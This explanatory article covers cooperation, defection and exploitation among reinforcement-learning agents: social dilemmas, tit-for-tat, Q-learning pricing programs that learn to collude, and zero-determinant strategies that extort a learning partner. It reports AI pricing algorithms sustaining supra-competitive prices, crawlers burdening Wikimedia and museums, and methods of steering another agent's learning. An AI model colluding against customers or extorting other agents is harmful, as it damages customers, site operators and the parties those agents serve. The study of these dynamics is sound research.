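# Cooperation and exploitation between AI systems trained by reinforcement learning

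## What does it mean for learning AI systems to have conflicting goals?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. When several systems share an environment and each learns from its own reward, they may learn to cooperate or to work against each other, or one may profit at another's expense, depending on how their rewards are related. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the field that studies these interactions. Much of its vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

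### From one learner to several

An *agent* is an AI system that observes a situation, acts, and receives rewards. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions. For a chess program the observation is the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward might be 1 for winning and 0 at every other moment. Since a reward can arrive long after the move that earned it, the agent does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counted for less:

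r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, while at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

One common method of training is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it compares that estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action now open to it, and shifts the estimate part of the way towards that figure:

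Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The number α sets the size of the shift, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it picks one at random to find out whether another action yields a higher return. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy's parameters directly, in a direction that raises the expected return. Neither method, in its basic form, refers to other agents.

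*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment with two learners as a Markov game. Each agent may see only part of the current state. Both agents act at once, and their actions together determine the next state and the reward each receives. If agent 1 follows policy π₁ and agent 2 follows π₂, agent 1's expected return is V₁(π₁, π₂). Agent 1 controls only π₁, but its expected return can also change when π₂ changes, and π₂ keeps changing because agent 2 is learning too. The best policy for agent 1 is therefore defined only for a given π₂.

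### Shared, opposed and mixed goals

How much trouble this causes depends on how the agents' returns are related. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents whose objectives are the same, completely opposed, or different but overlapping. Game theorists call these interactions common-interest, zero-sum (or, more generally, constant-sum) and mixed-motive games. Two robot arms that earn one joint reward for lifting a crate play a common-interest game. Chess is zero-sum, since whatever one side gains the other loses. A buyer and a seller play a mixed-motive game because both gain from a deal but they disagree about the price.

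Two-player zero-sum games are in one respect the easiest to train for. A strategy that belongs to an equilibrium guarantees a player a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong agent without knowing whom it will meet. Common-interest and mixed-motive games offer no such guarantee. They often have many solutions that work well when all the agents follow the same one but badly when they follow different ones, like driving on the left and driving on the right. Hammond and colleagues hold that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive. They expect the same of interactions between AI agents that faithfully serve different users, because the users' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

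Two agents can have "the same goal" in two senses, so people can easily mistake a mixed-motive or zero-sum game for a common-interest one. If both agents pursue a prize that only one can win, their goals are *symmetric*, meaning that a description of one fits the other once the names are swapped. These goals conflict because the agents rank the outcomes in opposite ways. If the agents instead form a team that wins the prize together or not at all, their goals are *identical*, meaning that every possible outcome is worth exactly as much to one as to the other. Hammond and colleagues count only identical goals as a common interest.

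The distinction matters in practice for software, which anyone can copy. Two instances of one model that run the same code with the same instruction to "maximise your own score" have symmetric goals, but those goals may directly conflict. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If every resident runs an identical copy with an identical instruction, the copies compete for the same tables, and the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will use.

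Members of human teams rarely have identical goals either. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two players on a sports team who both want to win the match but also care about which of them scores the winning point. A developer can give several AI agents exactly the same goal much more easily than a coach can give one to players, but agents with the same goal can still fail to cooperate.

### The prisoner's dilemma

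The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it with a story about two prisoners whom the police invite to betray each other. The two players choose at the same time. Each either *cooperates*, taking the action that is better for the pair, or *defects*, taking the action that benefits itself and harms the other. The payoffs below are used throughout, with agent 1's listed first in each cell.

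| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives agent 1 more in both cases, so it does not need to predict what agent 2 will do. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for agent 2. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

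Game theorists express this with the concept of a *Nash equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines it as a pair of moves that are best replies to one another, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its own move alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round. From mutual cooperation, either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one agent cooperates, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. From mutual defection, an agent that switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Choosing at random between the two moves does not help, since any chance of cooperating lowers the agent's average payoff.

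A *social dilemma* is a mixed-motive game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all act selfishly. Leibo and colleagues test for it with the four payoffs: T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (here 5); R, the reward of mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment of mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker" payoff (0). Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S, or 6 > 5). Agents must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both. The test is slightly broader than the everyday sense of a dilemma because it includes the game called Stag Hunt, where the only motive is fear and an agent has reason to defect only if its partner might.

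The two cells where one agent receives 5 and the other 0 are cases of *exploitation*, in which one agent gains from another's cooperation without cooperating equally in return. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game for which an alternative would be better for one agent and no worse for the others. Mutual defection fits this definition because both agents would do better with 3 each. One-sided exploitation does not, because any alternative that gives the cooperator more gives the defector less. A system of agents can therefore be free of conflict in this technical sense even when one agent exploits another.

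### What repetition changes

An agent that meets another only once has no reason to consider how the other will respond later, but agents that meet repeatedly can answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation. This pattern is called *reciprocity*. Its simplest form is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, in which computer programs played the repeated game against one another. It won both, the second against a field of 63 whose designers had all seen the earlier results. Axelrod credited its success to the fact that it is never the first to defect, retaliates, forgives, and is easy for other programs to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no strategy is best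 against every set of opponents. Unconditional defection, for example, does better than tit-for-tat against programs that ignore the past.

How well does cooperation pay against tit-for-tat? The answer depends on the discount factor, which in a repeated game does the same work as a fixed probability that there will be another round. An agent that always cooperates receives 3 in every round, and its return is

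3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat receives 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, because tit-for-tat defects from then on. Its return is 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Steady cooperation is better when 3/(1 − γ) > 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 > 5 − 4γ, which means γ > 1/2.

An agent playing against tit-for-tat can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, rather than defect permanently. Because tit-for-tat copies the agent's previous move, the agent receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a return of 5/(1 − γ²). Steady cooperation earns more when 3/(1 − γ) > 5/(1 − γ²), or 3(1 + γ) > 5, which means γ > 2/3.

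| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, starting with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | **5.25** | 5.21 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | **7.81** |
| 0.9 | **30.00** | 14.00 | 26.32 |

An agent needs to compare only these three courses. Tit-for-tat remembers a single move, so its opponent always faces one of two situations (tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, or about to defect), and some fixed choice for each is at least as good as any more complex strategy. When the discount factor is above 2/3, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation, so two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. If the discount factor is read as the probability of another round, 2/3 corresponds to an average of three rounds, so the game does not have to be long. A learning agent can play tit-for-tat only if its observation includes the other agent's last move.

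If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0. Each then averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. By the same inequality as before, the player due to retaliate first would do better to cooperate instead whenever γ exceeds 2/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore generally not *subgame perfect*, a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium that requires the strategies to remain best replies after any history of play, including histories that would not occur if both players followed them.

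Tit-for-tat is not the only equilibrium of the repeated game. The best reply to an agent that always defects is to always defect, so permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor. There are many others, as shown by the *folk theorem*, which got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as the game can produce it and each player gets more than it could secure alone, which here is 1. The agents can both cooperate in all of the rounds, none of them, or any fraction in between, and their payoffs can be unequal. Suppose that agent 1 defects in every other round while agent 2 always cooperates, and that any departure from this pattern triggers permanent mutual defection. Agent 1 averages 4 and agent 2 averages 1.5. Since mutual defection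 would give agent 2 only 1, it does best to keep cooperating if it is patient.

The folk theorem thus shows which outcomes can last once agents reach them. It does not predict which equilibrium two agents will reach, or guarantee that agents learning by trial and error will reach a good one. Agents that learn independently mostly end up defecting.

Cooperation in a repeated game also needs an uncertain ending. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect what follows, so they have no reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

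### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent chooses between two actions, cooperate and defect. Real agents steer vehicles, write code or fetch web pages, and no single action among these is "cooperate". Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to policies. They define a *sequential social dilemma* as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. To test whether a game qualifies, they choose a measurable behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. They then play the policies against each other in all combinations and use the returns to calculate T, R, P and S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these values pass the same test as before.

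In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, for example, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. Apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers measured how often each policy used the beam. The cooperative set consisted of policies trained where apples were plentiful and removal was short, and the defecting set consisted of policies trained where apples were scarce and removal was long.

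The payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, as did those of a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt prey and both receive a reward if they are close together when it is caught. But the same change in conditions encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other. A payoff table can show that a dilemma exists, but it omits much of what determines whether agents will learn to cooperate.

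The delay before the other agent responds also matters. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but a single round of action and response can take many steps. If 41 steps pass between a selfish act and the other agent's response, the effective discount factor is 0.99⁴¹, or about 0.66, which is already below the 2/3 that tit-for-tat requires with the payoffs above. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) still uses the concept and provides a faster set of such games for training and testing. It uses Schelling diagrams to confirm that each game is a dilemma. These diagrams plot what a cooperator and a defector would each earn against the number of other agents that cooperate, which extends the test beyond two players.

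Web crawlers, which collect pages and images for training AI models, are an everyday example of conflicting goals among many players. Each operator gains by downloading everything as fast as possible, while the site pays for the traffic and all its other visitors share the delays. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that the bandwidth Wikimedia used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. This is because human readers mostly visit popular pages, which nearby data centres keep copies of, while crawlers also request obscure pages that the core data centre has to supply. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, the GLAM-E Lab's survey of cultural institutions, found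 that 39 of 43 respondents had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those 39 blamed bots gathering training data. Some had noticed the rise only when their collections went offline.

Crawlers follow rules that their operators set, so the case illustrates the incentives but not the learning. How closely it fits the model depends on whether the operators expect to return and whether a cooperative option exists. A company that copies a site once and leaves has, in effect, a discount factor near zero. In a comment beneath the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia editor HaeB objected that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so a considerate operator had no better option than crawling. Mueller replied that bots were also scraping material already available in bulk.

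The Museums Association's *Sector warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026) describes University of Edinburgh research with 115 people and bodies in the heritage sector. They were willing to share data with AI companies, but by November 2026 the bot traffic and the lack of any dialogue with those companies had driven many institutions to put up firewalls. The researchers warn that these firewalls are closing off collections that are meant to be open.

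## Why do systems that learn independently usually end up defecting?

A learning agent develops its behaviour through many small adjustments, each meant to raise its own return. In a social dilemma, most of these adjustments make defection more likely, even when the game repeats and both agents would earn more by cooperating. This is the usual result for *naive learners*, agents that improve their own return and treat the other agents as a fixed part of their environment.

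### The slope in a single round

Take one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. If agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, agent 1's average payoff is

V₁ = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

Agent 1, a policy-gradient learner, moves its probability of cooperating, p, in whichever direction raises its expected payoff, V₁. With its partner's probability of cooperating, q, held fixed, the slope of V₁ in p is −(1 + q). The slope ranges from −1 against a partner that always defects to −2 against one that always cooperates, so each learning step lowers p, and p falls fastest against the most cooperative partner. The same is true for agent 2, so both move toward defection. A neural network adjusts its internal parameters rather than p itself, which changes how fast p falls but not the direction. Some language models also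 drift toward defection.

Suppose both agents start at 0.5 and change their probability by 0.1 times the slope at each step.

| Learning step | Probability of cooperating (both agents) | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

If only agent 1 had taken the first step, its payoff would have risen from 2.25 to about 2.48. But agent 2 took the same step, and both ended up with 1.93. The slope of V₁ in q is 4 − p, or 3.5 at the start. Agent 1 therefore gains 1.5 per unit decrease in its own cooperation but loses 3.5 per unit decrease in its partner's. A naive learner's update leaves out the partner's larger effect because the learner does not control q.

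### When the partner can respond

In a repeated game, agent 1 can influence q if the partner reacts to what agent 1 does. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after agent 1 cooperates, and with probability b after agent 1 defects. If agent 1 cooperates with probability p in every round, the partner cooperates at the rate q = pa + (1 − p)b, and we can assume that it also cooperates at that rate in the first round.

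One extra unit of cooperation costs agent 1 the same 1 + q as before. In the next round it also raises the partner's cooperation by a − b. Each unit of the partner's cooperation is worth 4 − p to agent 1, discounted by γ because it arrives a round later. More cooperation therefore pays only if

γ(a − b)(4 − p) > 1 + q.

The difference a − b measures how reciprocal the partner is, and it equals 1 for tit-for-tat. Against this partner, the condition for an agent that already always cooperates (p = 1) becomes 3γ > 2, or γ > 2/3, the same threshold as in the comparison of fixed strategies. The table applies the condition with γ = 0.96.

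| Partner | a | b | p | Gain next round | Cost now | More cooperation pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | No |
| Slightly reciprocal | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.50 | No |
| Clearly reciprocal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.36 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Partly trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.74 | 1.13 | No |

An untrained partner responds about the same way to cooperation and defection, so a − b starts near zero and agent 1 learns to defect. The partner is also learning, and agent 1 does not yet reciprocate either. If agent 1 cooperates with fixed probability p, the slope of the partner's payoff is −p(1 + p) with respect to a and −(1 − p)(1 + p) with respect to b. At p = 0.5 both slopes are −0.75, so a and b fall together and no reciprocity develops.

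When p has dropped to 0.2, the slopes are −0.24 for a and −0.96 for b. The partner now meets defection far more often than cooperation, so b falls much faster than a. This produces some reciprocity as a by-product, but usually too late and too weakly, as in the last row of the table. The requirement becomes easier to meet as cooperation disappears, since a − b need only exceed 1/(4γ), about 0.26, when p and q are both near zero. The outcome can therefore depend on the payoffs, the starting policies and how much of a is left once b has collapsed.

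In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated this process in a population of 2,500 gradient learners that all played one another. A cooperator gave up a fixed amount of payoff so that its partner gained a larger fixed amount. Cooperating more therefore raised an agent's payoff only against a partner whose a − b exceeded the ratio of the loss to the gain, here 0.5. When every agent learned at the same rate, the whole population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied widely, b still collapsed first, but slow learners that had started with a high a still had a high a at that point. They made cooperation worthwhile for the rest, and the population settled near *generous tit-for-tat*, a strategy that always cooperates after its partner cooperates and sometimes cooperates after its partner defects.

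Purely selfish learning can therefore produce cooperation in a large and varied population. Two agents that meet only each other lack this group of slow learners. Wolfe and Plotkin also found that small random changes to the learning steps rescued cooperation in a population with equal learning rates, but not in an isolated pair.

### A moving target

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment will respond to an action tomorrow as it does today. Under that assumption, and with enough exploration, Q-learning converges on the best policy. A second learner breaks the assumption because its behaviour keeps changing, a problem known as *non-stationarity*. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that there is no guarantee that several Q-learners will converge, or that they will be in equilibrium if they do.

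Non-stationarity also favours defection. Early in training, agents try many actions at random, and a random partner's choices don't depend on what the agent does (a − b = 0). Agents therefore learn that defection pays during the period when they explore most. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, confirm that when both players choose at random, the only policy consistent with the resulting value estimates is to always defect. By the time an agent's partner has become predictable enough to reward cooperation, the agent may cooperate too rarely to discover this.

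Several policies can be stable once two learners have reached them. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, solved for the cases in which both agents use the same fixed rule and remember one round. As Bertrand and colleagues summarise the result, there are three such rules:

- *Always defect*.
- *Grim trigger*, which cooperates only as long as both players have cooperated.
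- *Pavlov*, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

The two cooperative rules are stable only if the payoffs and the discount factor allow it. Always defecting is stable in every case.

Which stable policies the agents reach depends on where they start and how they learn. This is the problem of *equilibrium selection*. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, argue that when there are many possible policies, constant defection often has the larger basin because it is simple, while conditional cooperation requires the right response to several situations at once. They used a range of payoffs to train policy-gradient agents that remembered the last round. Cooperation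 emerged reliably only when the payoffs made it the better move whatever the partner did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

### Early experiments with two learners

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) separated the difficulty of the game from the difficulty of facing another learner by having Q-learners play against either a fixed tit-for-tat program or another Q-learner. All the Q-learners found the best reply to tit-for-tat, but they had trouble against other learners, which changed as they adapted and had no built-in tendency to encourage cooperation. Sandholm and Crites also varied how much history the agents received, whether the agents stored their estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they explored. Agents with longer histories, tables and longer exploration did best.

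*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest measurements for naive gradient learners. Each agent's policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round, so every agent could have represented tit-for-tat. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one agent defected, it received 0 and the other received −3. With these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.96, cooperating earns a higher return than defecting only if a − b exceeds 0.52, a stricter requirement than in the game above.

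Over 50 training runs, the naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent mutual defection. The result was the same whether the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games or computed them exactly, so noisy data cannot explain the defection. Agents in the same study that took account of their partner's learning mostly learned to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues also tested neural networks in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they can, each averages zero points. The naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, although each would have done better if both had kept to their own.

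### What Gathering and Wolfpack add

Cooperation and defection are about equally easy to carry out in these games, but not in Gathering and Wolfpack, and this changes what agents learn. Leibo and colleagues gave each agent its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values Q(s, a), and each agent treated the other as part of the environment. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game with the beam, they trained agents for 40 million steps under different conditions. Agents used the beam more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. They hardly fought when apples were very plentiful, since one agent could not have collected them all anyway. Differences between conditions appeared early and mostly persisted, and when further training changed how often agents fired, they nearly always fired more.

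In Wolfpack, the wolves cooperated more when the bonus for catching the prey together was larger and when a second wolf could be farther away and still count as present. Some cooperated by meeting first and then hunting as a pair, others by finding the prey and waiting for their partner before attacking.

Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of each behaviour. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival with a beam takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. Larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack, so greater capability does not consistently make agents more selfish or more cooperative.

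A higher discount factor also led to more defection in both games, even though reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma needs a high one. In Gathering, removing the rival increases an agent's reward only later, so only an agent that values future rewards has a reason to do it. Without a partner that retaliates in a way the agent can learn from, valuing the future more can make long-term exploitation more attractive.

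### Q-learners that reach cooperation

Some independent learners do cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learning can carry two players from permanent defection to the Pavlov rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their players remember one round and train by self-play, which here means that both read their moves from a single table of estimates. The starting estimates are "optimistic", so the table credits cooperation with more than mutual defection really yields. In the simplest case, without exploration, the process runs as follows:

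1. Both players defect. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards its true value until it falls below the untested estimate for cooperating.
2. Both players now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation sinks in turn.
3. When that estimate falls below the one for cooperating after mutual cooperation, both players cooperate in every round.

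The proof depends on the shared table. Because both players switch in the same round, neither ever cooperates alone or exploits a cooperator. They experience only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation gives the higher reward. Naive gradient learners move toward defection because exploiting a cooperator gives an even higher reward, but these players never encounter that reward.

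Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore a little and adjust their estimates in small steps. In their simulations, no run reached cooperation when agents explored 20% of the time. Deep Q-networks also learned Pavlov after training against a random opponent. The researchers call reliance on self-play the major limitation of their analysis, but they cite simulations in which separate Q-learners still mostly played Pavlov.

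The result also depends on the payoffs. Pavlov is stable only if the discount factor γ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P), where T, R and P are the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, γ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. An agent that defects against Pavlov gets 5 and then 1, which is worth more than 3 and then 3 whenever the later payoff is discounted. The simulations used a game with a stronger incentive to cooperate.

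### Pricing algorithms and the dispute over punishment

The best-known exception comes from economics, where cooperation between learners harms customers. Two firms that sell similar products face a social dilemma: both earn more if both charge high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered both prices from the previous period, and received no instruction to collude. On a scale from 0% (the profit under ordinary competition) to 100% (the profit of a monopoly), the programs reached 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle.

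To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Profits also fell close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to the future, as we would expect if the threat of retaliation sustained the high prices.

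*Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion *genuine* when rewards and punishments sustain high prices, and *spurious* when the programs have merely failed to discover a profitable price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested which applies in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in nearly the same market, reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced price cut, and then froze the policies to study them more closely.

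Their results weaken the punishment account considerably. When they forced a program to *raise* its price, its rival responded with the same price war, as other researchers had found. In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible combination of past prices, so the pair would have returned to high prices after any disturbance. A one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best plan against the frozen partner, which may involve a longer series of changes, raised profits by 17.5% on average. It still raised them by 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour stabilised, as Calvano and colleagues had required.

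Pairing programs from different training runs cut coordination by 80%. When an opponent started by cooperating but permanently punished any undercutting, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods. An agent that had learned reciprocity as a general rule would have kept cooperating with such an opponent.

Calvano and colleagues dispute the idea that prices drift back mechanically. After a small forced cut, both programs lower their prices further before raising them, which the researchers consider hard to explain except as punishment. Prices therefore recover after a costly price war, which is enough to make a brief cut unattractive, but this does not show that the programs would resist a better-planned deviation. The evidence now favours the view that the retaliation is real but protects only against simple deviations and works only between programs that trained together.

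These programs use experience differently from naive gradient learners. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, so an outdated estimate can keep it away from a profitable price cut indefinitely. A gradient learner that still tries both actions keeps finding out that defection pays. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Asker and colleagues used simulations to trace high prices to the Q-learner's way of updating. Prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for the prices they had not chosen. The small number of available prices also matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let programs choose among 200 prices rather than 15, with the same amount of training, their index of price coordination fell from 0.64 to 0.23, where 0 is the competitive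 price and 1 is the monopoly price.

There is less evidence from real markets. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. This is consistent with the software learning to coordinate, but it does not show which algorithm the software used. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

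## How does one learning system come to exploit another?

Two naive learners usually end in mutual defection, where neither profits from the other. One can exploit the other only if they differ, for example in how far ahead they look or in whether they learn at all. There are three main routes:

- *Plain defection* against a partner that cooperates whatever happens.
- *Extortion* of a partner that adapts. The extortioner keeps to a strategy against which the partner earns most by always cooperating, while the extortioner takes the larger share of the gain.
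- *Steering* what a partner learns. The exploiter changes its own behaviour over time, so that the partner's learning steps lead to policies the exploiter can profit from.

Naive learners discover simple defection on their own, but it works only if the victim doesn't adapt, because a victim that learns will soon defect too.

Extortion and steering work because the victim adjusts its policy to raise its own return. An agent that controls how that return depends on the victim's behaviour can therefore influence what the victim learns. An agent that did not try to raise its own return could not be extorted.

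### A strategy that fixes the split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that simple strategies can force an unfair split in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. A player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson call these strategies *zero-determinant* because a certain determinant becomes zero in their proof.

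In one of their examples, player X ensures that its average *surplus* (payoff minus the mutual-defection payoff of 1) is three times player Y's. The table shows how X's probabilities of cooperating produce this ratio.

| Last round (X, Y) | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus − 3 × Y's | Probability that X cooperates next | Change from X's last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
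| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts a cooperative move as 1 and a defection as 0, then subtracts X's last move from its next probability of cooperating. Each entry is exactly 1/26 of the entry in the fourth column. A short proof by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, starts from this kind of match:

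1. X cannot switch from cooperation to defection more than once more often than it switches back. Over a long game, the changes in the last column therefore average zero.
2. The fourth column is always 26 times the last, so it averages zero too.
3. X's average surplus is therefore three times Y's.

No step depends on Y's strategy. Press and Dyson also proved that Y gains nothing from a longer memory or from changing its strategy during play. The relation holds for average payoffs in an endless game, and approximately in a long finite one.

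X controls the ratio but not its own payoff, which depends on how often Y cooperates. If Y always cooperates, X switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. X then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, or about 1.91. The next table gives the payoffs when Y cooperates at random at a fixed rate.

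| Y cooperates | X cooperates | X's average payoff | Y's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 14% | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 46% | 3.20 | 1.73 |
| 100% | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Y does best by cooperating every time, which gives it nearly twice the payoff of mutual defection but far less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

### Why a learner gives in

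Suppose that Y has learned to always defect, so both players get 1 per round. If Y cooperates once, it loses 1 in that round. X then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each round in which it cooperates alone, it does so again with probability 1/2. On average, X cooperates alone for 7/13 of a round, and each such round gives Y 5 instead of 1. Y therefore gains about 2.15 on average from X's response, for a net gain of about 1.15, and X's net gain is three times as large.

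The learning rule that leads to defection against an untrained partner leads to cooperation against an extortioner, because the extortioner's moves depend on the learner's. Press and Dyson simulated players that climbed the gradient of their own payoff against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs shown, the extortioner reached its maximum payoff of 3.94, while the learner got 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens, but found no exceptions in many more trials.

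As the factor grows, X's best payoff approaches a limit of 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, which leaves Y almost no reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, the same family of strategies includes tit-for-tat, which gives both players equal payoffs.

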